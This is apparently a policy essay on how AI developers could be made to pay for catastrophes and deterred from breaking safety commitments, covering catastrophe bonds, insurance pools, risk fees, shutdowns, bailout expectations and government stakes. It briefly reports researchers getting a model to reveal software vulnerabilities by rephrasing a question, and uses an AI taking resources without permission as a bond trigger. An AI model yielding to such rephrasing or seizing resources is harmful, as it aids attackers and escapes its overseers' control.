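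CSIS warns against copying the nuclear scheme too closely. Reactors are at known sites, and an accident at one damages a single area. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses worldwide, and lawyers could argue for years over whether the model or its user was to blame. But it would be easier to decide who should pay into a pool for AI. Five developers could match the nuclear industry's $16.3 billion by promising a little over $3 billion each.

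California created a pool that collects money before fires happen. PG&E, the state's largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in claims from wildfires linked to its equipment. Later that year the state set up a $21 billion wildfire fund for its three big private utilities. Their customers pay half through electricity bills, and their shareholders pay the other half. A utility covers the first $1 billion of claims in a year, largely through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. If regulators find that the utility acted carelessly, it must repay the fund, but usually only up to a cap.

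In January 2025 the Eaton fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Southern California Edison's power lines were suspected of starting it. The fund's administrator warned that claims from this one fire could use up the whole fund. In September 2025 the legislature arranged another $18 billion, again half from customers and half from shareholders.

Unlike the nuclear scheme, the fund had money ready for victims, and it probably spared Edison a bankruptcy like PG&E's. But the state had to reinforce it after just over six years. The fund also limits what a careless utility can lose. Edison's cap is about $4 billion, so with the first $1 billion of claims added, a $20 billion fire would cost its shareholders at most about $5 billion. An AI pool with the same kind of cap would reintroduce the judgment-proof problem at companies that could afford to pay more.

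Both schemes also show how hard it is to charge for risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the American government used to charge nuclear operators for its guarantee based on a plant's generating capacity. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. Gil Friedman's formula has the same weakness if it counts only computing power, model size and revenue. It would discourage developers from building large models, which may be useful, but two developers of equal size would pay the same even if only one was careful.

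### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide another layer without waiting for a developer's rivals to pay. In the AI Frontiers proposal, a developer sets up a bankruptcy-remote company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the investors' money goes to pay for the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

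The coupon has to exceed what investors expect to lose, because they could lose everything in a single year. If L is the expected yearly loss as a share of their money and m is the multiple they demand for taking the risk, then

coupon = L + m × L

AI Frontiers guesses that L would be 2%. Catastrophe bonds have usually carried multiples of about 2 to 5, and higher ones when the risk was new or hard to model, so the proposal assumes 4 to 6 for AI. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%.

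The market-size estimate is based on what developers might be willing to spend. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million of bonds at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. AI Frontiers suggests that legal requirements and growing investor confidence could raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion of bonds within years. A law could require developers to spend more, since $10 million is a trivial sum for Anthropic or Google.

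The limit would then be how much investors were willing to buy. Catastrophe bonds worldwide totalled roughly $60 billion at the end of 2025, and most covered storms and earthquakes. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes. An AI disaster might well cause one, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

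#### What the developer still has to lose

When a disaster occurs, the bonds help victims with the investors' money, so they do not directly punish the developer. They affect its behaviour only through the coupon, which AI Frontiers proposes raising or lowering according to an independent safety rating.

The high multiple strengthens this incentive. If a safety measure reduces L by 0.1 percentage points and m is 5, the coupon falls by 0.6 points. The $250 billion developer will adopt the $1 billion measure only if it saves another $0.75 billion a year. It would save that much with $125 billion of catastrophe bonds, whereas it would need $750 billion of cover from a guarantor charging a fair fee.

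But $125 billion is about twice the size of the market. A developer with a fifth of the first $500 million would save only $0.6 million a year by adopting the measure. Even that saving assumes that the rating agency notices the improvement and that the coupon changes quickly. If the coupon stays fixed until the bond matures, a developer that becomes careless after the sale pays nothing extra until it needs a new bond.

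#### Choosing the trigger

The bond's terms have to define the disaster precisely. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger. A court award of damages is accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment, but may not match the harm that people suffer. A total for AI losses across the industry avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but gives each developer less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

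The World Bank's pandemic insurance shows how a trigger can delay payment. In 2017 the bank arranged $425 million of cover through bonds and related contracts. Before any payment, the terms required an outbreak to last at least 12 weeks and to meet tests for deaths, spread and growth. The cover paid out about $196 million for the coronavirus, but only in April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

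Under another proposal, each developer would write the trigger for its own bond and independent auditors would assess it. Supporters expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow, but investors should accept a lower one, because a bond that almost never pays victims is safer to own. Auditors could expose a bad trigger, but a regulator would have to reject it on the victims' behalf.

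### The government's layer

The US government already provides the top layer for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged very high prices. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer the cover and shares their losses. Carpenter and colleagues explain that each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums. If the attack is large enough, the government pays most of the rest. It later recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance, depending on the size of the losses. Even this programme has a ceiling of $100 billion a year.

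*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would insure the insurers against extreme ones. Stetler's pool would therefore differ from Gil Friedman's, which pays only after a catastrophe. Without a large industry layer, the government would start paying at a much lower level of losses. In the tower above, removing the pool would leave taxpayers or victims with about $70 billion of the $125 billion in harm.

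If the government recovered its money through a surcharge on all commercial insurance, restaurants and shops would help pay for a disaster that an AI developer caused. A surcharge on developers alone would be fairer, but the government would collect it after the disaster, when some of them might be bankrupt.

#### Charging for the risk beforehand

Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers pay before anything goes wrong. They would have to join a government insurance programme before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect the chance and cost of disasters that no private insurer could cover.

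At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the expected unpaid harm from the $250 billion developer is $17.5 billion a year, as calculated earlier. A fee of that size would be more than a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue at the October rate. The $1 billion safety measure would reduce the fee by $1.75 billion, so the developer would adopt it.

This incentive exists whether or not the government can pay victims, because the developer pays the fee while it is solvent, whatever happens later. The fee therefore works like a tax on risk. Trout considers the fee clearer and more predictable than Weil's punitive damages, which a developer would face only after a near miss and a lawsuit.

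The risk is hard to estimate. The fee falls to $1.75 billion if experts put the yearly chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, and rises to $175 billion, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue, if they put it at 10%. Disagreements about AI are at least this wide. Gil Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparable, while one in ten put it at 25% or more.

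Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts that uses the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts are rewarded for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If the group expects 20% of experts to choose "1 in 100" and 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. An expert who thinks most of the others are answering honestly can then expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

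Developers would take part because they know their own models best, but they would want to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and making sure independent experts far outnumber developers. The method rewards honesty, but if the experts all share the same mistaken belief, the fee will still be wrong.

The government would spend the fees on safety research. Trout would let developers choose projects to support and have the government add more money to those with many supporters. Under this formula, called quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, while a project with a single $4 million contribution would get no extra money. This rewards research that several developers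 find useful, though they could abuse it by agreeing to fund one another's favourite projects.

Insurers could help estimate the other half, how much a disaster would cost. The terrorism programme gives them a detailed scenario each year and asks what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI catastrophes. The exercise would be cheap, since the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and the answers would show where each layer ought to begin and end.

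### Who pays above the tower

No private layer comes close to covering a pandemic. Even if the industry pool were ten times larger, at $1 trillion, and the developer and its rivals could pay in full, private money would cover about $1.06 trillion, or less than 7% of the $16 trillion loss.

The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so paying the remaining $15 trillion would take all of its revenue for about three years. It could borrow, but it would have to repay the debt by taxing a population that included the victims. About half of the $16 trillion also represents early deaths and damaged health, which money compensates for poorly. The public therefore bears most of the top layer whether or not the government has promised to pay for it. A promise mainly shifts some of the loss from the victims to the rest of the public.

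An American promise might not help people in other countries, either. The $16 trillion covers only the United States, and a pandemic that began with an American company's model would also kill people in countries that had never received fees or taxes from that company.

Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof too if the disaster threatens human existence. Compensation from any layer would be worthless in that case. A fee could still make the disaster less likely, because the developer pays it beforehand. If the government covered the top layer without charging for it, the developer would save nothing by reducing that part of the risk.

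## Licences, compute access and other stakes that are not money

Every layer in the tower pays out money, and the threat of a bigger bill does not deter a developer that has no more money to lose. But the developer may still have a licence to sell its models and computers to run them on, and its managers may want to keep their jobs. The threat of losing the licence, the computers or the jobs can make the developer more careful, although these penalties would not compensate victims.

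### Using money first

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, examines when nonmonetary penalties are worth using. The case for them is stronger if the offender has few assets, is likely to escape punishment, gains a lot from the offence or can do great harm. The first three conditions make it more likely that the fine needed to deter the offence exceeds what the offender owns. Even a developer with $250 billion could not pay a large enough fine if breaking a promise would gain it $415 billion.

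Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, prove that a government should use fines to their limit before it adds prison. In their model, someone commits an offence if

g > p(f + αx)

where g is the gain, p the chance of getting caught, f the fine, x the length of the prison term and α the sum that the offender would pay to avoid each unit of prison. The fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth. A fine moves money from one person to another, so society as a whole loses nothing. Prison costs both the prisoner and the taxpayer. If an offender still has money, the government can therefore raise the fine, shorten the sentence and deter just as well at a lower cost.

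Shutting down an AI company resembles prison in that nobody receives the sales the company loses, and its customers lose a service. Suppose a company that breaks its commitment would forfeit a $20 billion bond and face a 60-day shutdown costing it $11 billion. If the company can add another $11 billion to the bond, the regulator can drop the shutdown and still deter the same breaches.

A non-monetary penalty adds to the bond in the same way as the future profit that a company would lose if caught. If the penalty costs the company N, the smallest one that deters a breach is

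N = G/p − F

The most expensive version of the 90-day wait required a $136 billion penalty, so a $50 billion bond would leave $86 billion to come from other penalties.

Adding a costly penalty is pointless if the offender would commit the offence anyway. D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, in *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, find that when the government can observe wealth, it should generally add either the longest possible prison term to a fine or no prison term at all. The long terms often go to people who can also pay large fines, probably because only the two penalties together deter them. The $20 billion company that could gain an expected $150 billion by cheating would still cheat under threat of closure if the regulator caught only 30% of cheats.

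A regulator might do better to bar such a company from the business. Kim and Koh work out when this is best for companies that can control only the size of the harm. In the earlier example, only companies with at least $300 billion adopted the measure that limited the harm, and a careless company caused expected harm of $20 billion a year. If companies with just under $300 billion that want to take part would gain less than $20 billion a year on average, the government should bar every company with less than $300 billion.

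Companies could also meet the threshold by buying insurance, but insurers now offer developers a few hundred million dollars of cover, so in practice the rule would exclude even the company with $250 billion. If $300 billion of cover were available at a fair price, it would cost $3 billion a year, and a company with only $3 billion could qualify.

The threat of a shutdown can also make a company pay money that it has hidden. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* (Polinsky, 2006) shows that when a government cannot see how rich offenders are, imprisoning those who do not pay their fines may help to make the rich ones pay. Many American states use a milder penalty for drivers, suspending their licences if they fail to pay a judgment for a car accident. A regulator could likewise suspend an AI developer until it paid its victims or refilled its bond. Shareholders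 might then put in money they did not legally owe to save the business.

### What a developer could lose

| Stake | Who could take it | How fast | Main cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sell a model | A regulator, or the Commerce Department through export controls | Overnight | Customers lose the model |
| Right to train the next model | A regulator, if a law gives it the power | Days | Better models arrive later |
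| Chips and cloud capacity | Cloud suppliers or the government | Hours or days if the developer rents them | Small if somebody else can use them |
| Government contracts | The agencies that buy the service | Months | Agencies have to replace it |
| Executives' jobs or freedom | A regulator or a criminal court | Months or years | Skilled managers leave, and prisons cost money |

A ban on selling stops revenue immediately. A ban on training leaves customers with the models they already use, but lets rivals catch up.

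When a company gains time by breaking its promise, a regulator can penalise it with delay instead of money and does not have to estimate G in dollars, provided that each day of lead is worth about the same. A developer that skips a 90-day wait gains 90 days. If the regulator catches 30% of breaches, a 300-day ban on training cancels the expected gain, and if it catches 90%, a 100-day ban is enough. This fails if the first company to reach some capability takes the whole market, because a later delay would not reverse that.

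Computing capacity is the stake most like money because another company can use what the offender loses. Amazon could rent Anthropic's chips to someone else the next day, whereas nobody can use the years a prisoner loses. A regulator can also take only part of a developer's capacity, such as a tenth. But it would have to specify what the developer must cut, or the developer might keep its training runs going and take the computers away from safety research.

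Cloud suppliers could cut off a developer quickly, but they have little reason to. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon more than $230 billion under contracts that both suppliers want to keep. A law or contract could require suppliers to suspend service when an independent panel finds a breach, while the developer keeps paying. Based on its bills for the coming year, Anthropic would then pay an average of about $194 million a day for computers it could not use.

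This power will weaken as developers build their own data centres. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic is building dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace computing it rents on short contracts. These contracts cost "significantly more" and were the main reason for its third-quarter operating loss. A developer that lost its long-term capacity could therefore buy some replacement, but at a high price.

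Personal penalties can deter people who might not be deterred by their company's losses. A fine of $1 million would hardly trouble an Anthropic founder with about $20 billion of shares, but a ban on running any AI company might. Polinsky and Shavell assume that rich people lose more from prison than poor people do, because they give up more income, so a shorter term may be enough to deter them. However, prosecutors would have to prove who made the decision, and executives might avoid learning about their models' dangers. Some careful people might also refuse to become executives.

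### The cost of 30 or 90 days without sales

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes, or about $184 million a day. The table compares a complete shutdown at that rate with the $50 billion cash bond discussed earlier. By late October, daily revenue was about a fifth higher.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Largest gain it deters if p = 0.9 | Largest gain it deters if p = 0.3 |
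|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day shutdown | $5.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 90-day shutdown | $16.6 billion | $14.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Forfeiting a $50 billion bond | $50 billion | $45 billion | $15 billion |

If Anthropic would gain $13.6 billion by skipping the 90-day wait, a 90-day shutdown would deter it at a 90% chance of punishment but not at 30%. Anthropic would have to go without sales for about nine months to lose as much as it would by forfeiting the bond.

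These figures treat lost sales as lost profit, which overstates the loss if Anthropic could avoid some expenses during a shutdown. Nolan gives operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. If Anthropic could avoid a fifth of these expenses, a 90-day shutdown would cost it about $13 billion. But some customers would not come back, and losing 10% of revenue for the next two years would add $13.6 billion.

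Anthropic could survive a 90-day shutdown. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years with no sales. OpenAI would lose just under $10 billion of sales in 90 days, less than Anthropic would, but it is already short of cash, so a long shutdown might bankrupt it.

A shutdown after a disaster also uses up money that victims could have claimed. If Anthropic kept paying all its expenses for 90 days with no revenue, it would have roughly $17 billion less. The regulator should therefore secure money for victims in a trust before it shuts the company down.

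The rule that money should come first is weaker for bonds than for fines. Polinsky and Shavell assume that fines are free to impose, which they admit is a simplification, but a bond costs the company money every year even if it never breaks a promise. At the 8% yearly cost used earlier, adding $16.6 billion to a bond costs $1.3 billion a year. The threat of a 90-day shutdown deters as much as that addition and costs almost nothing until the regulator carries it out. If a shutdown costs customers as much as it costs the company, for a total of $33 billion, the threat is cheaper than the larger bond as long as shutdowns happen less than about once every 25 years.

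### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most advanced models, after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The models returned on July 1.

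Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly prompted the order. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this to the White House. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same things without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so analysts disagreed about its motives. A bond scheme that relied on rivals to report breaches would raise similar doubts about the rivals' motives.

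Anthropic's quarterly figures do not show the cost of the withdrawal separately, but they give a rough upper limit on lost sales. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, so a complete shutdown for 19 days would have cost about $2.4 billion. Anthropic kept selling its older models and probably lost far less. Its revenue for the quarter still grew by about 144%. Growth slowed to 47% in the next quarter, but Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and the slowdown may have been unrelated to the June withdrawal.

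Some of the harm fell on people outside the company. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that businesses use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so withdrawing them hurts defenders as well as attackers. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, expected foreign customers to look for suppliers in their own countries and OpenAI to hesitate before releasing its next model.

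The withdrawal shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market overnight without a licensing law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the country now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on frontier AI disclaims one.

This case is poor evidence that such a power deters unsafe conduct, because Anthropic had not broken a safety commitment. A penalty can change a company's behaviour only if the company knows beforehand what would trigger it. Wysopal complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government had decided the models were dangerous.

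### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security.

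Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The loss of contracts took effect slowly. By mid-June, about three months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The effect on Anthropic's total sales seems to have been small, since its annualized revenue more than tripled between February and late May. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns more broadly of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, because customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

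The designation punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction on the use of its models, whereas a safety bond would punish a company for dropping one. The episode still shows that a developer may accept the loss of a large customer rather than change its policy, at least while its other sales are growing quickly. For a company in that position, losing government contracts would be too small a penalty to stop it from dropping a valuable safety commitment.

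### When the threat of a shutdown fails

Governments seldom use penalties as drastic as closing a company. *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1987) argues that because such penalties are costly, a good system imposes them rarely. With perfect information, courts would never have to impose them, because everyone they could deter would obey. Real courts know less, so they sometimes have to impose them. A record without any shutdowns could therefore mean that developers are keeping their promises, or that they have stopped believing the government would punish an important company.

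A regulator's threats are more credible if the penalties start small. It could begin by halting one training run for 30 days, and stop sales only if the developer still did not comply. This would also protect customers, who could keep using existing models while they looked for another supplier. A hospital or a bank that has built its software around Claude may need months to switch. If customers can switch easily, a shutdown harms them less and hurts the developer more, because those customers may stay with the new supplier.

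A government can also use this power, like the power to take a bond, for purposes unrelated to safety. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour shows this danger is real, even though the appeals panel later upheld the designation. Arbitrary use also weakens deterrence, as wrongful forfeiture does with a bond. If a developer has a 30% chance of a 90-day shutdown when it breaks its promises and a 20% chance when it keeps them, the threat deters it from breaking them for gains of up to $1.7 billion. If keeping them carried no risk of a shutdown, that figure would be $5 billion.

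An independent panel could reduce this risk by ruling on each breach of a published commitment, with a fixed maximum penalty and a right of appeal. The appeal would have to be very quick, because the June withdrawal was over in 19 days, while the first court ruling described above came months after the designation.

Losing its licence can cost a company much more than claimants could collect from it. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and claimants could collect $250 billion of that, a permanent ban could destroy much of the other $1.25 trillion. The ban would also make any shares in escrow nearly worthless, so a regulator cannot add the full value of those shares to the full value of the licence when working out what the company stands to lose.

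But a licence is worth no more than the profit the company could still earn with it. Even the threat of permanent closure cannot deter conduct that would gain the company more than its own value multiplied by the chance of punishment. The same limit applies if a company stakes all its shares. A developer close to failure has little future profit to protect. After a catastrophe, customers may already have left and governments may have stopped all frontier training, which would make a licence to train models almost worthless.

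## When the government is expected to rescue the company

Staking cash, shares or a licence does little to make a developer careful if it expects the government to return them. Governments sometimes back down when a penalty would ruin an important company. The earlier calculations did not account for this, because they assumed that a company caught breaking its commitment loses what it staked.

### The rescue discount

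Let b be the chance that the government waives the forfeit, or gives the company the same amount back, once the bond is due. The expected penalty falls from pF to

p(1 − b)F

and the smallest bond that deters a breach rises to

F = G/(p(1 − b))

If b is 0.5, the bond has to double. The table applies this to the version of the 90-day wait in which a company gains $13.6 billion by cheating and has a 90% chance of getting caught.

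| Chance of rescue (b) | Bond needed | Largest gain that a $50 billion bond deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15.1 billion | $45 billion |
| 0.25 | $20.1 billion | $33.8 billion |
| 0.5 | $30.2 billion | $22.5 billion |
| 0.75 | $60.4 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 0.9 | $151 billion | $4.5 billion |

With good monitoring, a $50 billion bond works until the chance of a government rescue reaches about 70%. If the company has a 30% chance of getting caught, the bond stops working once the chance of rescue reaches about 9%.

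Raising the bond may not help, because losing a larger bond does more damage to the company and gives the government a stronger reason to rescue it. Suppose the chance of rescue rises in proportion to the bond and reaches certainty at $200 billion. If caught, the company then expects to lose $50 billion with a $100 billion bond, but only $37.5 billion with a $150 billion bond.

The same discount applies to ordinary liability. The $250 billion developer in the earlier example saved $0.25 billion a year by adopting a $1 billion safety measure. If its shareholders think there is a 50% chance that the government will cover their losses after a disaster, they save only $0.125 billion a year.

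### Creditors, shareholders and penalties

People use the word "bailout" for three different things, and they do not all weaken a bond.

In a rescue of creditors, the government makes sure that lenders, suppliers or customers get their money. When it saved the insurer AIG in 2008, AIG's trading partners received full payment, but the government took almost 80% of the company and the old shareholders lost most of their money. A rescue like this leaves the penalty for an AI company's owners largely intact, but it does indirect damage. Lenders who expect the government to repay them have no reason to ask the safety questions that lenders asked after the Apex ruling, and they will lend more to a company that already has too little to lose.

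A rescue of shareholders puts money into the company and lets the existing owners keep the benefit. In 2020 Congress gave passenger airlines $25 billion to pay their staff, mostly as grants, and the airlines' shareholders kept their shares. If an AI company forfeited $50 billion and then received a $50 billion grant, the grant would cancel its shareholders' loss. A government that buys new shares at a fair price does not make up that loss. If it puts $50 billion into a company worth $150 billion and takes a quarter of the shares, the old shareholders' stake is still worth $150 billion.

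A waiver is cheaper than either, since the government only has to do nothing. The coal regulators granted a kind of waiver when they did not make struggling operators replace their bonds. Such a waiver does not appear in any budget, and the public may never hear of it.

### Promises that a government will not want to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a sensible government may fail to carry out a sensible threat. In their example, nobody should build on a flood plain, and the government says it will not pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, dams become worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

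A regulator that holds a safety bond has the same problem. By the time it discovers a breach, the threat of forfeiture has failed to prevent it. Taking the money might weaken a company that hospitals, banks and the army rely on, so forgiving the breach can then look like the better choice. The developer can foresee this when it decides whether to wait the 90 days.

Even Gil Friedman, who wants developers to pay, would consider making rivals pay before the responsible developer has run out of money if that developer is unusually well placed to reduce future harm. One of his options is to let an administrative authority decide when rivals start to pay. But nearly every frontier developer does safety research and could say that it was close to a breakthrough. Such an exception would therefore raise b for all of them, and most for those with the best-known safety teams.

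Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 how the same thing happens with loans. The Hungarian economist János Kornai had used the term "soft budget constraint" for state-owned firms that kept losing money and kept receiving more. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lender cannot at first tell good projects from slow ones. Suppose a slow project needs $10 billion now and another $10 billion later, and then returns $15 billion. It loses $5 billion overall, so nobody should start it. But once the first $10 billion is spent, lending another $10 billion brings back $15 billion, so the lender does it. Borrowers who expect this propose slow projects.

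Having many small lenders can solve the problem. If the first lender cannot afford the second round, it has to bring in another, who takes part of the return. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project well, so the project earns less and a second round may not be worth funding. This makes slow projects less appealing, but small lenders may also refuse slow projects that are worthwhile. A national government, unlike a small lender, can always afford another round.

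### Evidence from banks

Banks can borrow more cheaply when investors expect the government to rescue them. Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton studied bonds traded in the United States between 1990 and 2012. Most financial companies paid more to borrow when they became riskier, but the largest paid hardly any more. This advantage saved the largest companies roughly 0.3 percentage points of interest a year on average, and more than one point in 2009. The economists did not find this pattern in other industries, which suggests that investors do not expect a rescue just because a company is big. That counts against assuming a high b for AI companies, though none of the companies in the study had the military importance that officials now attach to AI.

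Expectations of a rescue can also fall. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu compared the price of insurance against default by the largest American banks before and after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. At the same distance from insolvency, the banks paid much more to borrow in the later period, and the implied chance of a government rescue was much lower. If a bank's chance of failure and its creditors' losses without a rescue stay the same, the extra interest the creditors demand is roughly proportional to 1 − b, so a fall in b from 0.6 to 0.2 would double it. Berndt and her colleagues think new laws and plans for closing failed banks caused much of the change. The method has to separate the fear of losses from investors' general nervousness after 2008, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

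Two banking crises in March 2023 tested these expectations. American regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including the many with balances above the insurance limit, but did not protect its shareholders. The Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which was losing deposits fast. The Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs ($17 billion) of "additional tier 1" bonds. Banks pay more interest on these bonds because the holders agree to lose their money if the bank gets into serious trouble.

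Credit Suisse's bondholders received nothing, so a government can impose losses that investors agreed to in advance, even during a panic. This was easier because UBS could run the bank without them. But the shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, partly because Credit Suisse had not met the conditions in the bond contracts, and FINMA said it would appeal. An AI company that forfeited a safety bond would also argue in court that the conditions for forfeiture had not been met.

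### The dispute over an OpenAI backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could help finance AI computing. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes her as wanting a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Storyboard18 reports that she expected a federal guarantee to lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against its equity.

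This would have been a rescue of creditors, arranged beforehand, but it could still have weakened a safety bond. If a guarantee let a company borrow 90% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre instead of 70%, the owners would put in $1 billion instead of $3 billion, and would have $2 billion less to lose if the project failed.

Friar withdrew the word "backstop" the same night. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place", according to The Blaze. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware, which also notes that OpenAI had asked for data centres to qualify for manufacturing incentives. A day later,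 officials quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) said a backstop was not being considered.

Sacks's reason for ruling out a rescue is better evidence than his promise, because an official can easily make that promise when no company needs rescuing. If customers really can switch to four other developers, the government has less reason to save the fifth. The argument would not hold if all five got into trouble together, which could easily happen because they depend so much on the same investors and suppliers. Sacks has also said that the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign page by The People United, treats that remark as a sign that a rescue is coming.

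Senator Elizabeth Warren did not accept the denials. In Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), she describes companies that take on debt and make risky bets until the government has to save them to protect the economy. If she is right, a company can partly choose its own b. A developer with $900 billion of computing commitments has given its suppliers and their shareholders a reason to lobby for its survival.

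Governments already help AI companies in smaller ways than a rescue. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits for data centres, direct investments in AI companies and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, which will power Microsoft's data centres. None of this refunds a penalty, but a government could use similar measures to put money back into a developer without calling it a rescue.

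### Government stakes and nationalisation

In 2026 the debate moved from government guarantees to government ownership. The government had already taken about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, largely in return for grants it had promised. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that Trump said in June 2026 that making the public a partner in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. When asked again in October about taking stakes in AI companies, Trump answered "I might",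 according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Even without a rescue, a gift of shares gives the government a financial reason not to enforce a bond. At the November values, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $62 billion and 5% of Anthropic $75 billion. If taking a bond lowered Anthropic's value by 20%, the government would lose $15 billion on its shares, while the forfeited money went to a fund for victims. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict between owning a company and regulating it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want the conflict, as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This suspicion fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI proposed the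 plan.

The government could also take over a whole company. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The price would determine whether this punished or rescued shareholders. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, so seizing all of Anthropic in good times might cost it more than a trillion dollars. If it paid a generous price after a disaster, it would be bailing the shareholders out.

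*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Porcaro thinks the prospectus may have left out. The government could seize only the founders' controlling share and the share through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Neither carries a claim on profits, so the compensation might be far below the company's value, although shareholders would sue and a court might reject the idea. The founders would lose control, and other investors would keep their shares in a company run by the government. A bond contract should therefore state that a seizure does not cancel the forfeit and that any amount owed comes out of the compensation.

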